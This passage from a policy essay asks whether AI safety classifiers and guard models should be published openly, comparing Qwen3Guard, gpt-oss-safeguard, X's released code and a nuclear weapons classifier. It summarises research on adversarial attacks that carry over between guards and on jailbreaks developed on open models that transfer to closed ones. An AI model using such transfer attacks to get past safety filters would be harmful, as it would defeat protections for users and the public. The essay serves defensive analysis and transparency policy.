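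The strongest claim for secrecy is that even a guard's existence should be hidden. Anthropic explained its hidden restriction on Fable 5 by arguing that people can probe a visible safeguard. Critics replied that secrecy prevents anyone from contesting a safeguard. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that they worried the restriction would stop academics from benchmarking the model or using it for public-interest research. Some also said it made any Anthropic release hard to trust.

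The critics have the better argument. Disclosing that a safeguard exists helps attackers very little, because a determined attacker who keeps getting poor answers will suspect a filter anyway. Disclosure also prevents researchers from publishing benchmark scores without knowing that a classifier had weakened the model.

### Whether attacks carry over

An open-weight guard is most dangerous to other products if attacks developed on it also work on their guards. The available measurements vary widely.

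*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tested images altered so that guards would wrongly block them. The images worked 76 to 86% of the time on the guard they were designed for, but only 0.7 to 3.7% of the time on the other guards. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how the guards process images. These images would pose little risk to a deployer using a different guard, but they could still work on products that use the same one.

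*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tested whether text that had fooled one of four smaller toxicity classifiers would also fool Llama Guard 2. On comments from Jigsaw, only 1.8 to 3.1% of the attacks carried over. This is weak evidence that Llama Guard 2 resists such attacks. An attack counted as carrying over only if the guard had judged the original text correctly, and the guard recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic comments in that dataset, so there were few toxic comments on which an attack could succeed.

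On ToxiGen, whose hate speech is closer to what Llama Guard 2 screens for, 8 to 15% of all attacks carried over, but for hateful text the share was 31 to 42%. The higher range is more worrying because an attacker usually wants to get hateful text through.

Attacks can carry over even more often between language models themselves. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that about three quarters of the attacks developed on an open model also drew harmful answers from closed OpenAI and Google models.

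None of these experiments measured how often an attack on an open guard works on a closed one, which is the figure a provider would most need before publishing its guard. A company with both kinds could measure this safely by having testers develop attacks on the open guard and try them on the closed one, then publishing only the success rate.

### The developers' case for open weights

OpenAI could run that experiment. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight guards based on an approach it first developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. The deployer writes a policy, which the guard takes as input with each piece of content, and the guard outputs a verdict with an explanation. For example, a video game forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, and a review site could write one about fake reviews.

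The argument for publishing a guard model is strong on ordinary platforms, because no central provider could anticipate every community's rules. OpenAI concedes that gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that it may be too slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. A small forum could probably afford to run it only on reported posts.

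OpenAI developed the release with ROOST, an organisation that promotes open-source safety tools. ROOST started with $27 million from OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls the guard a shared resource that nobody can withdraw, and argues that "closed systems concentrate risk".

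The closure of Perspective makes the first point persuasive. But permanence also means that OpenAI can't withdraw flawed copies of gpt-oss-safeguard.

ROOST also overstates what outsiders can learn from the release when it describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a moderation model "currently used in some of the most consequential products for safety". OpenAI says it doesn't serve the released weights through ChatGPT or its API, so an audit of them can't establish how often ChatGPT's safeguards are wrong. The difference also protects OpenAI to some extent, because the open model an attacker practises on is related to the internal one but not identical.

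Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard come with fixed categories, which a deployer can read before adopting either model. This matters because some of the categories are debatable. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists "politically sensitive topics", which it defines as deliberately spreading demonstrably false information about matters such as government actions, historical events or public figures. A news forum might not want to enforce that rule, and the licence allows it to change the guard.

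The Qwen3Guard report also gives results for each test set, which helps readers check its headline figure. That figure is an average F1 score of 90.0 on English prompts for the largest model, higher than any rival's. The guard has a strict and a loose setting, and the average uses whichever did better on each test set, but a deployer normally has to choose one before seeing the results. Averaging the published scores for each setting separately gives about 86 for both, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival called PolyGuard.

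Qwen's description of the training data is also useful, although the data are private. The guard supports up to 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages supply 94% of the examples. A deployer whose users write in other languages should test the guard in those languages before relying on it. An attacker could also use these figures to guess where the guard may be weak, but could find this out without them by trying a few languages.

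A description of a guard model's training data can't replace the data. The Qwen team says that adding safe examples makes a guard more permissive, but also says it trained its strict model on extra safe examples and its loose model on extra unsafe ones. The team may have swapped the two when writing the report. An outsider with the data and training code could check whether it did.

Kim, Choi and Kim had access to a filter's weights, so they were able to show that including a little dialect text in training could nearly remove its bias against dialects. A commercial customer without the weights could have measured the bias but not tested that fix.

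### Published filters and hidden labels at X

X, formerly Twitter, shows that a company can publish a lot of code without revealing how its classifiers make decisions. It released much of the software that chooses posts for its main feed in 2023 and again in 2025. The 2023 release included the training code for four safety models, but Twitter withheld others "because of the adversarial nature of this area". The Knight First Amendment Institute called the missing code a significant omission.

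Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the 2025 release, which has about 615,000 lines of code. They started with the finished feed and traced each decision backwards until they found its source or reached a dead end, meaning a model, service, list or setting that the running code needs but the release doesn't contain. They found 13 dead ends. At ten of these, an auditor can see at most which outside service the code calls and what kind of answer it returns.

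For example, four of the moderation filters can remove posts that Grok, X's language model, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Anyone can read the code that removes the posts, but the release doesn't include Grok's instructions or define "spam". Someone whose post disappeared could learn that X has a spam filter, but not why Grok labelled the post spam. The filters are also off by default in the published code, and X hasn't released the live settings, so outsiders can't tell whether the filters are running.

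A label's name is poor evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer cite Meta's AI agent Muse, which describes certain blocked addresses as on a "safety blocklist". According to files posted online, the list includes the websites of the BBC, the New York Times and the Associated Press.

Published code can also mislead auditors. X's release contains parts from 2023 that the newer system no longer uses, including 36 references to settings that the current code doesn't define. An auditor who thought these parts were still in use could accuse X of something it had stopped doing.

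Bekavac and Mayer want X to publish Grok's instructions, accuracy figures for each label, the live settings and a guide to which code runs. They find some secrecy understandable, because publishing every moderation rule and safety threshold would help coordinated groups evade them. But the release also leaves out accuracy figures, which would help spammers very little.

Even with Grok's weights, an auditor couldn't settle every dispute, because the model may label the same post differently on a second run. The auditor would also need the labels that X stored when it made the original decisions. The researchers could study only the published code, and they didn't analyse the rewritten version that X released in January 2026. The version they audited suggests that an auditor would learn more about wrongful removals from a table of error rates than from 615,000 lines of code.

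### Insults and weapons

For toxicity filters, the condition set out above mostly favours publishing the weights. Thousands of forums could use the filter, and people who speak different dialects can find mistakes that its developers would miss. One missed insult can hurt someone, but moderators can delete it and improve the filter. Over-blocking is also a serious harm, because it silences some of the groups the filter is meant to protect. The main weakness is that deployers may update slowly, so a provider that publishes a filter should also maintain a list showing them when to replace it.

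The case for publishing is weaker for weapons classifiers. Few people have the expertise to improve them, and some who do can't discuss what they know in public. A single missed request could contribute to a disaster. Publishing the weights would do little to speed up repairs, because the company running the classifier can repair it centrally, as Anthropic did when it replaced Fable 5's biology classifier in August. The training examples may themselves be dangerous.

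Even so, a company can publish how well a weapons classifier performs. Anthropic built one for nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons development from subjects such as nuclear energy and medicine, in a form the company could lawfully use. Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts and reported that it caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones.

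Those two figures, together with the overall accuracy of 96.2%, imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. With no false alarms among 80 prompts, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as almost 4%, at 95% confidence. In real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic resolved these errors by reviewing several flagged conversations together.

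The NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, which is more scrutiny than most classifiers get. But the agency had helped design the classifier, so this wasn't an independent audit. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards. Swire would call this information sharing, since it gives other defenders the method without making the classifier public.

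### Options between open and closed

A provider could use different rules for the two kinds of classifier.

| Item | Toxicity filter | Weapons classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public | Public |
| Policy | Public in full | Public outline, with details for vetted testers |
| Test results | Public, broken down by group and language | Public error rates, with missed requests for vetted testers |
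| Scores | Available to any user | Available to vetted auditors |
| Weights | Public | Private |
| Training data | Public after removing personal details | Private, with access for authorised experts |

Publishing the policy is the easiest step. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released written rules for protecting teenagers that gpt-oss-safeguard can apply directly. Other platforms can copy or criticise these rules whichever guard model they use. A provider of a weapons classifier could explain which subjects it restricts and why, while sharing its list of specific prohibited requests only with testers.

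Giving vetted auditors scores is safer than giving them weights. If 20 outside groups each held a copy of the weights and had a 1% chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% a year. The provider couldn't undo a leak. Auditors with score access send their prompts to the provider's computers, and the provider can close a stolen account. But the provider can also see the auditors' prompts, and could tune the classifier to them before the audit ends. A contract could require the provider to freeze the version under test and stop its developers from reading the prompts until the auditors have finished.

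Voluntary access can also end. In September 2026 eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that UK AISI would not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the institute had tested earlier Claude safeguards during development. Only selected US organisations had access to the model. UK AISI could still find weaknesses later, but not in time for them to be fixed before release.

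Vetted access would be more dependable if a law or long-term contract guaranteed it. Auditors would also need the right to publish error rates without the provider's approval. Otherwise, the provider would get free advice on fixing its classifier, while deployers and blocked users would learn nothing new.

A company has little reason to keep the weights of a retired toxicity filter secret. If Jigsaw released Perspective's models, as Hartmann's group has asked it to, researchers could keep testing them, and attackers would gain almost nothing unless Jigsaw still uses closely related models elsewhere.
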